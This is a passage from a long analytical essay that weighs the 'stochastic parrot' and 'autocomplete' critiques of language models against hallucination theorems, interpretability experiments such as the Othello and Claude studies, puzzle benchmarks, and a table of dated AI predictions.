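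By "form" they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning, in their definition, is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs (e, i), in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, or what a speaker can use the expression to convey. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a real window. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. The argument then has four steps:

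1. Meaning links expressions to intents, and intents concern things outside language.
2. A language model learns from form alone.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover the link.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

A thought experiment supports the third step. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then he cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. He does well when A chats about her day, because small talk only has to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. O doesn't know what a coconut is, so he sends "Cool idea,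 great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages, and A may well accept it. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O has no useful help to offer, and A would notice the deception if she survived.

Bender and Koller make the same point with an example from programming. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never shown a program's inputs or outputs. They admit that asking it to run a program would be ridiculous, and argue that this is because the training material lacks what the task requires.

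The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise was accurate for the models Bender and Koller had in mind, such as GPT-2. The third premise is harder to assess because they draw two conclusions from it. One, that O could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, is hard to deny. The other, that his messages will sooner or later give him away, is a prediction about behaviour. They defend this prediction by saying that people constantly have new things to communicate, so O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a finite procedure can cover infinitely many cases. A child who has learned to carry digits can add numbers that nobody has added before. If O worked out some of the procedures behind the messages, he could answer many new messages without having memorised replies to them.

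The 2020 paper reports that GPT-2 answered the bear question with "You're not going to get away with this!" A reader's comment on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay that sorts the arguments in this dispute, mentions a riskier example from the paper, which claimed that no pure language model could correctly complete the sentence "Three plus five equals".

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, used the octopus argument to support the parrot label. In their full definition, the system joins word sequences from its training data "haphazardly". They also wrote that a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent or in "any model of the world", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is a decent reason to doubt that the model intends to communicate, but a poor one to conclude that it contains no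 representation of the world, since people write a great deal about the world.

Bender and Koller had some experimental support. They describe a test of reasoning about arguments on which BERT, a Google language model from 2018, had done surprisingly well. Other researchers added altered copies of the questions, each with one part negated, so that telltale words no longer pointed to the right answer. BERT's score fell to chance. This shows that BERT had relied on those words, which is a good reason to distrust high scores in general, but it doesn't show that later models use the same shortcut.

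### What the training objective leaves open

The main reply to the parrot argument is that a training objective does not determine what mechanism a system learns for meeting it. Training reduces prediction errors by whatever method the network can find, and for some text a good method is to work out what the text is about. In the written record of a chess game, for example, a program that keeps track of the pieces will predict the next move better than one that only knows which moves often follow each other.

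A table of word sequences would be poor at predicting new text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible sequences of five tokens. That is more than a trillion times the number of weights in GPT-3, and most of these sequences have never appeared anywhere. A model that continues a new sentence sensibly must therefore generalise somehow, though it could do so through a large collection of shallow tricks.

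*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out that the argument from training would also count against people, because evolution, the optimisation process that shaped human brains, did not aim at reasoning either. This reply shows only that a richer mechanism is possible, and finding out whether a particular model has one requires experiments on its inner workings. For the same reason, *Against LLM Reductionism* separates the complaint that models are unreliable, which Marcus supports by collecting their mistakes, from the complaint that their inner workings are "shallow". A model, like a person, could have a sophisticated mechanism and still be unreliable.

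The critics reply that their point concerns meaning, not usefulness. Bender and Koller wrote that models learn a reflection of meaning that is "very useful in applications". They also argued that if a model trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, that would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. This reply protects their argument from counterexamples, but it also means that the argument does not support claims about what models cannot do. If a system can translate without understanding, lack of understanding is no reason to expect it to fail at translation, and the same may be true of law or chemistry.

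Critics have sometimes gone beyond the narrower point. In a lecture on medicine at a children's hospital in Toronto, Bender (2023) said that there were "almost no appropriate use cases" for the technology. The octopus thought experiment cannot support this claim about usefulness by itself, but she also gave other reasons, including bias and misleading fluency.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* counts at least seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". Some are testable, such as the claim that apparent reasoning will collapse on unfamiliar problems. Another is that only someone whom others can hold to account for their words can take part in reasoning. No engineering result could refute this claim, but it doesn't help an employer judge what a program can do. The essay argues that the shared label lets critics who lose on one claim move to another without saying so.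 Some critics have openly narrowed their claim instead. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the original "stochastic parrots" paper, wrote in a 2026 post that whole AI systems, as opposed to the language models inside them, do not count as stochastic parrots. *On Flocks*, which favors the phrase "stochastic flocks", is also "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" when describing agents.

### What changes with reinforcement learning

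The second premise of the octopus argument no longer fits the models most people use. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, and they exempt systems that receive other information. Colleagues had pointed out that the Java code on GitHub contains unit tests, which specify the output that code should give for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, provided its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

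Reinforcement learning on programming tasks supplies something similar. Developers run the model's code against tests and reward the model when the code passes, so the reward depends on what the code does. This connects Java code to what programs do, but it doesn't connect the word "coconut" to coconuts. Ratings from people provide a looser connection. If A threw the octopus a fish for every message she liked, he would get better at pleasing her, but would learn about the island only as far as her approval depended on it.

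The journalist Kelsey Piper argued against the autocomplete label by pointing to the later stages of training in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026). She installed the original GPT-2, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with invented history about a president who resigned under fire, whereas a current chatbot answers the question. Piper concluded that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see comes from the work developers do after building the text predictor.

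Her demonstration doesn't establish that much. GPT-2 is also far smaller than current models, as she acknowledges, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of later training from the effect of size. She also argued that a mere predictor of likely words could not write deliberately unlikely text on request. But the request is part of the text the model continues, and strange sentences are likely to follow such a request. One of her readers objected that every model still predicts tokens and that nearly all its information comes from the first stage of training. Even if that is right, it doesn't limit what the model can do, just as producing one word at a time doesn't limit a person dictating a proof.

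### What mathematicians have proved

Some critics look for the limit in mathematics. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu and colleagues prove that every language model must give wrong answers to some questions. They treat a model as a computable function that turns each question into an answer, and they count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination. Their proof uses an old method called diagonalisation:

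- List all the models of a certain kind as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and all possible questions as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on.
- Choose a "correct" answer to s₁ that differs from the answer h₁ gives.
- Choose a "correct" answer to s₂ that differs from the answers of both h₁ and h₂, and continue in this way.

Model h₁ is then wrong about every question, h₂ about every question from the second onwards, and every model on the list about infinitely many. The proof is sound, but it defines the correct answers so that the models on the list get them wrong. It does not show that models must be wrong about medicine or history, or how often. The same construction works for any list of computer programs, whether or not they predict words, and it would work for people if brains compute. Xu and colleagues also discuss problems that take too long for any model with limited running time, but no other program with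 the same limit can solve those problems either.

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proved something closer to practice in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They compare writing a correct answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid, on a test where half the answers are valid and half are errors. For a model fresh from pretraining, they show that

rate of wrong answers ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged answers − small corrections

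The corrections are small when possible wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. A model that misjudges 10% of answers will then write wrong ones at least about 20% of the time. Errors are hard to avoid for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

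Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training doesn't remove hallucination. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model that is right with probability p can expect p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, points from answering, so it gains by answering only when p is above 0.75. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable, since a program could answer a fixed list of questions and say "I don't know" to the rest. Xu and colleagues conclude that it is inevitable, partly because their definition counts "I don't know" as an error.

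Neither result limits what a system can achieve at its best, because a system that often errs can still produce something remarkable if someone can check its work. Suppose each of a model's attempts at a proof has an independent 1% chance of being correct, and a program can verify proofs. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. This method doesn't help with a question about someone's symptoms, because no program can pick out the right answer.

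A third group of theorems concerns what models can compute. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers before producing each token. A transformer that answers immediately therefore has the same number of steps however long the problem is. For example, someone might shuffle five cups a thousand times and ask where each one ended up. Complexity theorists have good reason to believe, though no proof, that no transformer can answer such questions immediately for shuffles of every length. But each step is easy if the model writes down the arrangement after every move.

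In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal studied idealised transformers that write out intermediate steps before answering. They proved that if the number of steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the problem, for instance as its square, these transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. That class includes most of what people use computers for. The theorem therefore refutes the idea that producing one token at a time restricts a model to simple tasks. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

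### What a speaker's profit proves

The interest claim often serves as a premise for the other two. The argument is that a company profits if people believe its product is powerful or dangerous, so the product is neither. This judges a claim by its source, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy. For example, a drug company profits when people believe its vaccine works, but the vaccine may still work.

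A speaker's interest in a claim does affect how strongly their statement supports it. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the claim that a new model can do a certain job, and then the company announces that it can. If the company would have said this whether or not it was true, the announcement isn't evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 30%. If the company is three times as likely to say it when it is true, perhaps because false claims get exposed, the odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, or about 56%. The estimate should fall below 30% only if the company is more likely to make the announcement when the claim is false, which many people who dismiss such announcements assume without argument.

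It therefore makes sense to discount a company's claims when its word is the main evidence, as with OpenAI's uncheckable claim about GPT-4 and new problems. The same applies when a company can choose which results to publish, since readers will see the successes and not the failures. A proof that anyone can check needs no such discount. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) advises people to ask who benefits if they assume that a system's output is accurate. She also lists questions about the training data and how the developers validated the system, whose answers bear directly on accuracy.

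Anyone in this dispute can commit the fallacy of dismissing an argument because of the arguer's motives. Bender complains that AI's promoters dismiss experts in other fields with "you're just trying to preserve your job". She is right to object, and the same objection applies when critics dismiss an engineer because his or her salary depends on AI. On the other side, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations" of the sceptics. Later they take the better position that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has a hidden motive.

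### How a weak system can do harm

As the case of the translators suggests, a critic can call AI weak and still consider it a threat to jobs. Doctorow argues more generally that a salesman only has to persuade the boss that AI can do a job for the worker to lose it, whether or not the AI can do it. In one of his examples, a hospital dismisses most of its radiologists and keeps a few to approve the machine's readings faster than anyone could properly check them. When the machine misses a tumour, the radiologist who signed off on the reading takes the blame. Bender describes a similar pattern, in which the people nearest an accident take the blame and shield the organisations that built and deployed the system. The term she uses, "moral crumple zones", comes from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

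Weak systems can also hurt people who never chose to use them. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation program turned his Arabic post, "good morning," into "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper adds that fluent output makes such mistakes harder to notice, so a system whose fluency improves faster than its accuracy may become more dangerous.

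An AI system can therefore be both weak and harmful if someone relies on it more than it deserves. If bosses can be fooled, a layoff that a company attributes to AI is not evidence of whether AI can do the work, though critics do not always accept this. How long the harm lasts depends on who notices the errors and whether they can do anything about them. A shop that loses customers has a reason to reverse its decision, but a benefits office that wrongly turns people away may face no pressure to do so.

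The argument does not apply to every kind of harm. A machine would have to be good at many things to seize control against people's resistance, so a critic can consistently fear AI in the benefits office and reject the takeover scenario. But a weak system could still contribute to a catastrophe if people put it in charge of something dangerous, such as weapons.

### From "not yet" or "only in films" to "never"

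The remaining arguments lead to the claim that AI risk is fiction. One starts from the weakness of present systems, which does not prove that future systems will be weak too. A better version adds that nobody knows a path from current systems to dangerous ones, so there is nothing useful to do yet. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared safety research on human-level AI to designing airbags before anyone has thought of the car. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who quote him, reply that AI already exists and acts in the world, and that safety methods may take longer to develop than the systems themselves. Both points are reasonable. Littman's comparison was also stronger in 2015, when he made it, than it is now that companies sell agents that carry out tasks on their own.

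They quote a similar reply to Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. Companies are already spending heavily to make AI more capable, so a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. This is a good answer to the charge that the worry is premature, though it assumes the companies will succeed.

Another argument in the survey, made by some sceptics, is that catastrophe requires a long chain of events and won't happen if one link fails. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call this incorrect because AI already does harm, but that doesn't answer an argument about catastrophe. Requiring many uncertain steps does lower the probability. Five steps with a probability of 80% each, given the steps before, yield about 33% together, and five steps at 50% yield about 3%. The result depends on the estimates for each step,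 and more than one chain may end in catastrophe. Even a 3% chance of human extinction would be frightening. The argument can therefore justify a lower estimate of the risk, but it doesn't justify calling the risk "fiction".

The argument that a scenario will not happen because it appeared in science fiction is invalid, since things invented for a story can later happen. Bender's list of early stories includes Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), in which household computers share a common store of information and one of them begins telling people how to commit crimes. Independently of the story, networked home computers arrived, and developers now train chatbots to refuse to give such instructions.

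A more careful critic would say that films make an AI takeover easy to imagine, and that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of what they can easily imagine. That is a good reason to distrust one's first impression and any detailed scenario, because each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. The same caution applies to people who find a takeover absurd because it reminds them of a bad film.

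## Laboratory experiments on how language models reach their answers

Researchers who study how language models compute answers have mostly found more structure than the word "autocomplete" suggests. But when researchers test models on unfamiliar problems, the models often prove less competent than their fluent answers suggest. Both findings bear on the capability claim, and they are easier to reconcile than they seem.

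Researchers can look inside a language model because they can read and change every number it computes. For each token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In the experiments below, researchers find out what those numbers represent, change some of them, and observe the effect on the answer.

### Unspoken steps in recent models

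In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published experiments, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that examined how language models reach their answers. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer, 8, depends on the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that a pattern for "spider" was present in the model's middle layers. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant" and left the other activations unchanged, the model answered 6.

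They found these patterns with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in one layer's activations affects what the model will produce, either immediately or later in the text. If h(ℓ, t) stands for the activations in layer ℓ at position t, the tool computes, for each layer,

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all positions t′ from t onwards

Averaging over 1,000 prompts shows what a pattern tends to make the model say in general, rather than in one sentence. The calculation yields one pattern for every token in the vocabulary because the model turns its final activations into a score for each token.

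Swaps like the one in the spider example often worked in a test of 50 questions, each with one unspoken step. Replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers.

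Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate word, such as replacing "spider" with "ant", typically took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, such as replacing "8" with "6". This suggests that the model used the intermediate word before it had computed the answer. If the "spider" pattern already contained some of the answer "8", so that swapping in "ant" also brought in a 6, the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

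Other results support the critics more than the headline finding does. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. They also suppressed the strongest of these patterns throughout the text. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while the model's predictions of ordinary text changed much less. A lot of fluent writing therefore seems to be produced by something like autocomplete, without the patterns that hold intermediate results. Those patterns account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

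Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the patterns to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and use in deliberate reasoning. The dispute over autocomplete depends on whether researchers outside Anthropic, which sells the models it studied, can reproduce the results, and not on whether this comparison is right.

Neel Nanda leads a team studying the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic. He tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model anyone can download, and described the attempt in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses Anthropic had invited. Nanda was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and he reported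 replicating the core claims. He was not convinced of all the details. His tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which he thought might be due to his team's mistakes or to a weaker model.

On two-step facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate word. Nanda suspected that his questions were too easy. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and arrive at Paris without first identifying France. He thought this was unlikely to explain Anthropic's results because of the difference in depth. The evidence for unspoken steps is therefore good for the Claude models and less certain for others.

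### The Othello experiment, step by step

The same reasoning is easier to follow in a small model whose "world" the researchers know completely. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one on the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the colour of every disc, and many will have flipped several times.

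The model's training text consisted of lists of moves, written with 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The text contained no rules, no picture of the board, and no statement that square C4 is next to B4. The model was trained to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. In games outside its training data, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

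Li and colleagues first checked whether the model had memorised games. An Othello game can open with any of four moves. They removed all the games that opened with one of them, C5, a quarter of the possible games, and trained a new copy of the model on the rest. Its error rate on the games it had never seen was 0.02%, so it could not have been looking up stored sequences.

They then asked whether the activations contained the board. To find out, they trained a second, much smaller program, called a probe, to read the model's activations and judge whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. They tried a simple probe, which just adds up the activations with different weights, and a more flexible one with an extra layer. A flexible probe might work out the board by itself from traces of the move list, so they also tested both on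 a network that had not been trained. These are the error rates for the seventh of the model's eight layers:

| Network | Simple probe | Flexible probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.7% | 26.2% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.8% | 11.4% |
| Trained on 20 million random games | 22.2% | 1.7% |

The flexible probe recovered the board almost perfectly from the model with the most training and did poorly on the untrained one, so the information came from training. The model in the middle row was trained on a far smaller collection of expert games, and its result suggests that a model with less training represents the board less accurately.

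Even an accurate probe does not prove that the model uses the board, because a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the model's internal board. Suppose it is black's turn, with a black disc on C4, a white disc on D4, and nothing on E4. Black may play E4, because that traps the white disc. If someone then alters the activations until the probe reads D4 as black, a model that relies on its internal board should stop predicting E4, unless another line of discs makes the move legal.

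To make such a change, they repeatedly adjusted the activations x in the direction that brought the probe's reading closer to the altered board B′:

x′ = x − α × ∂loss(probe(x), B′) / ∂x

Here α sets the size of each adjustment. The researchers had to repeat the edit in five successive layers because later layers otherwise tended to restore the original disc.

To score the result, they counted the legal moves on the altered board, took the same number of the model's most probable moves, and added up the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the model's unedited predictions. Each illegal move included displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means the model made about one wrong move in every 17 boards. The edited model's predictions also closely matched the legal moves on another 1,000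 boards that no legal game can reach, and that no training game could therefore have contained, with an average of 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 without the edit.

Later work strengthened the result. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues found that even a simple probe can read the board if it labels pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", which makes sense for a model that predicts both players' moves in turn. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with accuracies of up to 99%, without giving the matching program any correct pairs.

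The experiment is a counterexample to the general claim that a system trained only to predict sequences can learn nothing except which items tend to follow which. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots, since Othello has fixed rules and 60 possible words, and the model had millions of games from which to learn those rules. The model also lacks what Bender and Koller call meaning. It would not recognise a wooden Othello board on a table, just as their octopus could not have picked out a coconut.

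### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

A program that planned only one word ahead would have trouble with rhymes, because it would start the second line of a couplet without having chosen a rhyme and have to find one at the end. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to write rhymes this way.

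The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable idea, and traced how the features influenced each other. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model chose another ending and changed the words leading up to it. Suppressing it anywhere else in the text had no effect. In 25 other poems, they inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

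Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some features or because the model does not always plan. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are the successes. The results show that this model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it plans.

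Their study of addition offers the sceptic more support. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another group used a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which it had not used. A model's explanation of its own working is therefore poor evidence of what it did.

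The model also used its arithmetic in text that did not look like a sum. The table entry for 6 and 9 became active in a list of astronomical observations, where the next measurement was due to end at minute 45, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model had learned arithmetic that it could apply wherever the text required it, even though combining two rough tricks to get the right answer may not look like an understanding of addition.

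### Puzzles that get longer

Puzzles allow a different kind of test, because a researcher can make them harder without changing the rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested models on four puzzles. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests, partly because models scored lower on the 2025 edition of one competition than on the 2024 edition, although people had done better on the newer one. The models may have done better on the older questions because they had seen them in training.

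The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. In the other three, the models had to swap two sets of checkers, rearrange stacks of blocks, and ferry pairs of people across a river.

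The main comparison was between "reasoning" models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write out long working before they answer, and ordinary versions without that working. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size both scored zero. As the reasoning models approached that size, they wrote less working, even though they were well below the token limit. Giving them an explicit method for solving the puzzle did not help.

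The paper appeared in June 2025 and drew a reply within weeks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), one of whose authors thanked Claude Opus for doing most of the writing, argues that the tests confused the ability to reason with the ability to type out an answer. One of its complaints is plainly right. The boat in the larger river puzzles holds three people, and no solution exists for six or more pairs, so a score of zero on those is not evidence of poor reasoning. But this problem affects only one of the four kinds of puzzle.

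The *Comment*'s complaint about length is partly right. Even at five tokens per move, a solution for 14 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the models were allowed. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the models' working got shorter while it was still well below the limit. The *Comment* attributes this to the models' having some awareness of how much they can write. If so, the models may have avoided writing out a long list they could have produced, and counting only complete lists does not distinguish that from being unable to produce one.

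A small, constant error rate can also cause a sudden collapse in accuracy. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time. It would complete the 127 moves for seven disks in 88% of attempts, the 1,023 moves for ten disks in 36%, and the 8,191 moves for thirteen disks in 0.03%. A graph of these results would show a steep drop, though the model would be no worse at any single move. This explanation works less well for the checkers puzzle, where a solution for ten checkers takes only 35 moves.

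The collapse matters to anyone who needs a model to carry out a long procedure exactly and has no way of checking it. It is weaker evidence that the models could not reason about the puzzle. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, and a programmer would write a few lines of code to print them. The models in the study could not do that because they had to list the moves themselves, but an agent could write the program and run it. The models also date from early 2025, so later ones may not fail at the same puzzle sizes.

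### Orbits without gravity and definitions without use

A model can predict something accurately without having learned the principle behind it. Similarly, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths well enough to predict their positions, decades before Isaac Newton explained those paths with a law of gravity that also applies to falling objects and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model trained on orbits had learned something like Newton's law or could only predict the paths, as Kepler could.

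One way to test what a trained model has learned is to give it a small amount of information about a new task and see how it fills in the rest. In one experiment, the task was to predict the force acting on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force points towards the sun and falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, so a model that had learned the law should tend to predict forces that fit it. The model predicted orbits well, but the forces it predicted did not follow the law.

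The failure has practical consequences. Vafa and colleagues found that models which lean towards the true principle do better when developers retrain them on new tasks that depend on it. A defender of language models can answer that the model in the experiment was trained only on orbits, while commercial models are also trained on physics textbooks. Kepler did not discover gravity from the orbits either. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to infer from accurate predictions alone that a model has learned the laws behind them.

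The same researchers tested models trained on Othello and reached a less favourable conclusion about them than Li and colleagues had. When these models had to generalise from a few examples, they tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, because a model can keep track of the discs to predict the next move and still fail to rely on them when it learns something new, since its training rewarded it only for predicting moves.

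In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues describe a similar gap in models that people use every day. Exams work for people because someone who correctly answers certain key questions about a concept can usually use it too. A student who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, for example, can normally finish a verse in it. The researchers found that language models often define a concept correctly and then misapply it, a failure they call "pervasive". They conclude that a test written for people may not measure the same thing in a model.

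This result is strong evidence against treating a good definition as proof of understanding. Textbooks and websites are full of definitions, so a text predictor should produce them easily. The result is weaker evidence that the model has no grasp of the concept at all, because people also recite rules they then break.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests how a model could have part of a concept. Gurnee and colleagues swapped a word such as "France" for "China" in prompts that asked for different facts about it, such as the capital, language and continent. If every part of the network used the same pattern for a word, every answer should have changed to match. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The method itself may have caused some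 of the failures, but the result also fits a model that uses a shared idea for some purposes and separate shortcuts for others. Such a model could define a term correctly and still get an example wrong.

### What remains of "just autocomplete"

If "just autocomplete" means only that a model produces text one token at a time, it is true of every language model described here, and no experiment on their inner workings could refute it.

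The experiments rule out "mere autocomplete" if the phrase means that a model only repeats sequences it has seen, or only knows which words tend to follow which. The Othello model played legally in games it could not have memorised, and its moves fitted board positions that no game could produce. Claude's answer about the web-spinning animal depended on a word that nobody had written. The narrower claim that a language model never prepares anything beyond the next word is also false, at least when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes some of its rhymes.

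Calling a model "autocomplete" can also mean that it is a patchwork of partial methods, which work on familiar material and may fail without warning elsewhere. The results on sums, orbits and misapplied definitions all support this version of the claim. But it is a claim about degree, since a model can have few or many such methods and developers can add more. Knowing that it is true isn't enough to predict what a given model will get wrong or what the next one will be able to do.

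None of these experiments tested Bender and Koller's argument about meaning, so a critic can accept every result and still deny that the models understand their words.

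## Test results, predictions and effects at work

The claim that AI will never accomplish anything impressive is a forecast, so the fairest test is to compare recorded versions of it with what happened. In 2023 Aaronson wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that every week events made a mockery of people who confidently said what AI would never do. He suspected that decades of broken promises had conditioned many of his academic colleagues to laugh. But he was counting only one side's mistakes, and a fair count must also include enthusiasts' confident predictions, which often came with dates.

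### Predictions with dates

The table lists eleven predictions in date order. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, made his in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, and Marcus made his first in an essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The last two come from Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* and concern the Millennium problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. One is the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. "Superforecasters" are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

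| Who and when | Prediction | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Wrong about the job: hospitals still train and employ radiologists |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Wrong: the year ended with none |
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | No pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals" | Wrong within the year |
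| LeCun, January 2022 | No text-trained model would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong about the example |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning was "hitting a wall" | Wrong about progress, largely right that unreliability would persist |
| Marcus, 2024 | Methods that rely on verification would help mathematics more than other fields | Right so far |
| Marcus and Miles Brundage, December 2024 | A bet on whether AI can do eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |
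| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong: Anthropic, his own company, reported just over 80% of its code in May 2026 |
| n+1, autumn 2025 | AI's improvement, already slowing, would stall | Wrong so far |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | A 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of the year | One did |
| Terence Tao, 2026 | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050 | It came in November 2026 |

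Enthusiasts and critics both predicted badly. The enthusiasts were mostly wrong about how soon hospitals, roads and companies would change, while the critics mostly misjudged what a program could do when given a problem. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI's use spreads more slowly than its abilities improve, although eleven predictions, several of them famous because they failed, are too few to prove it.

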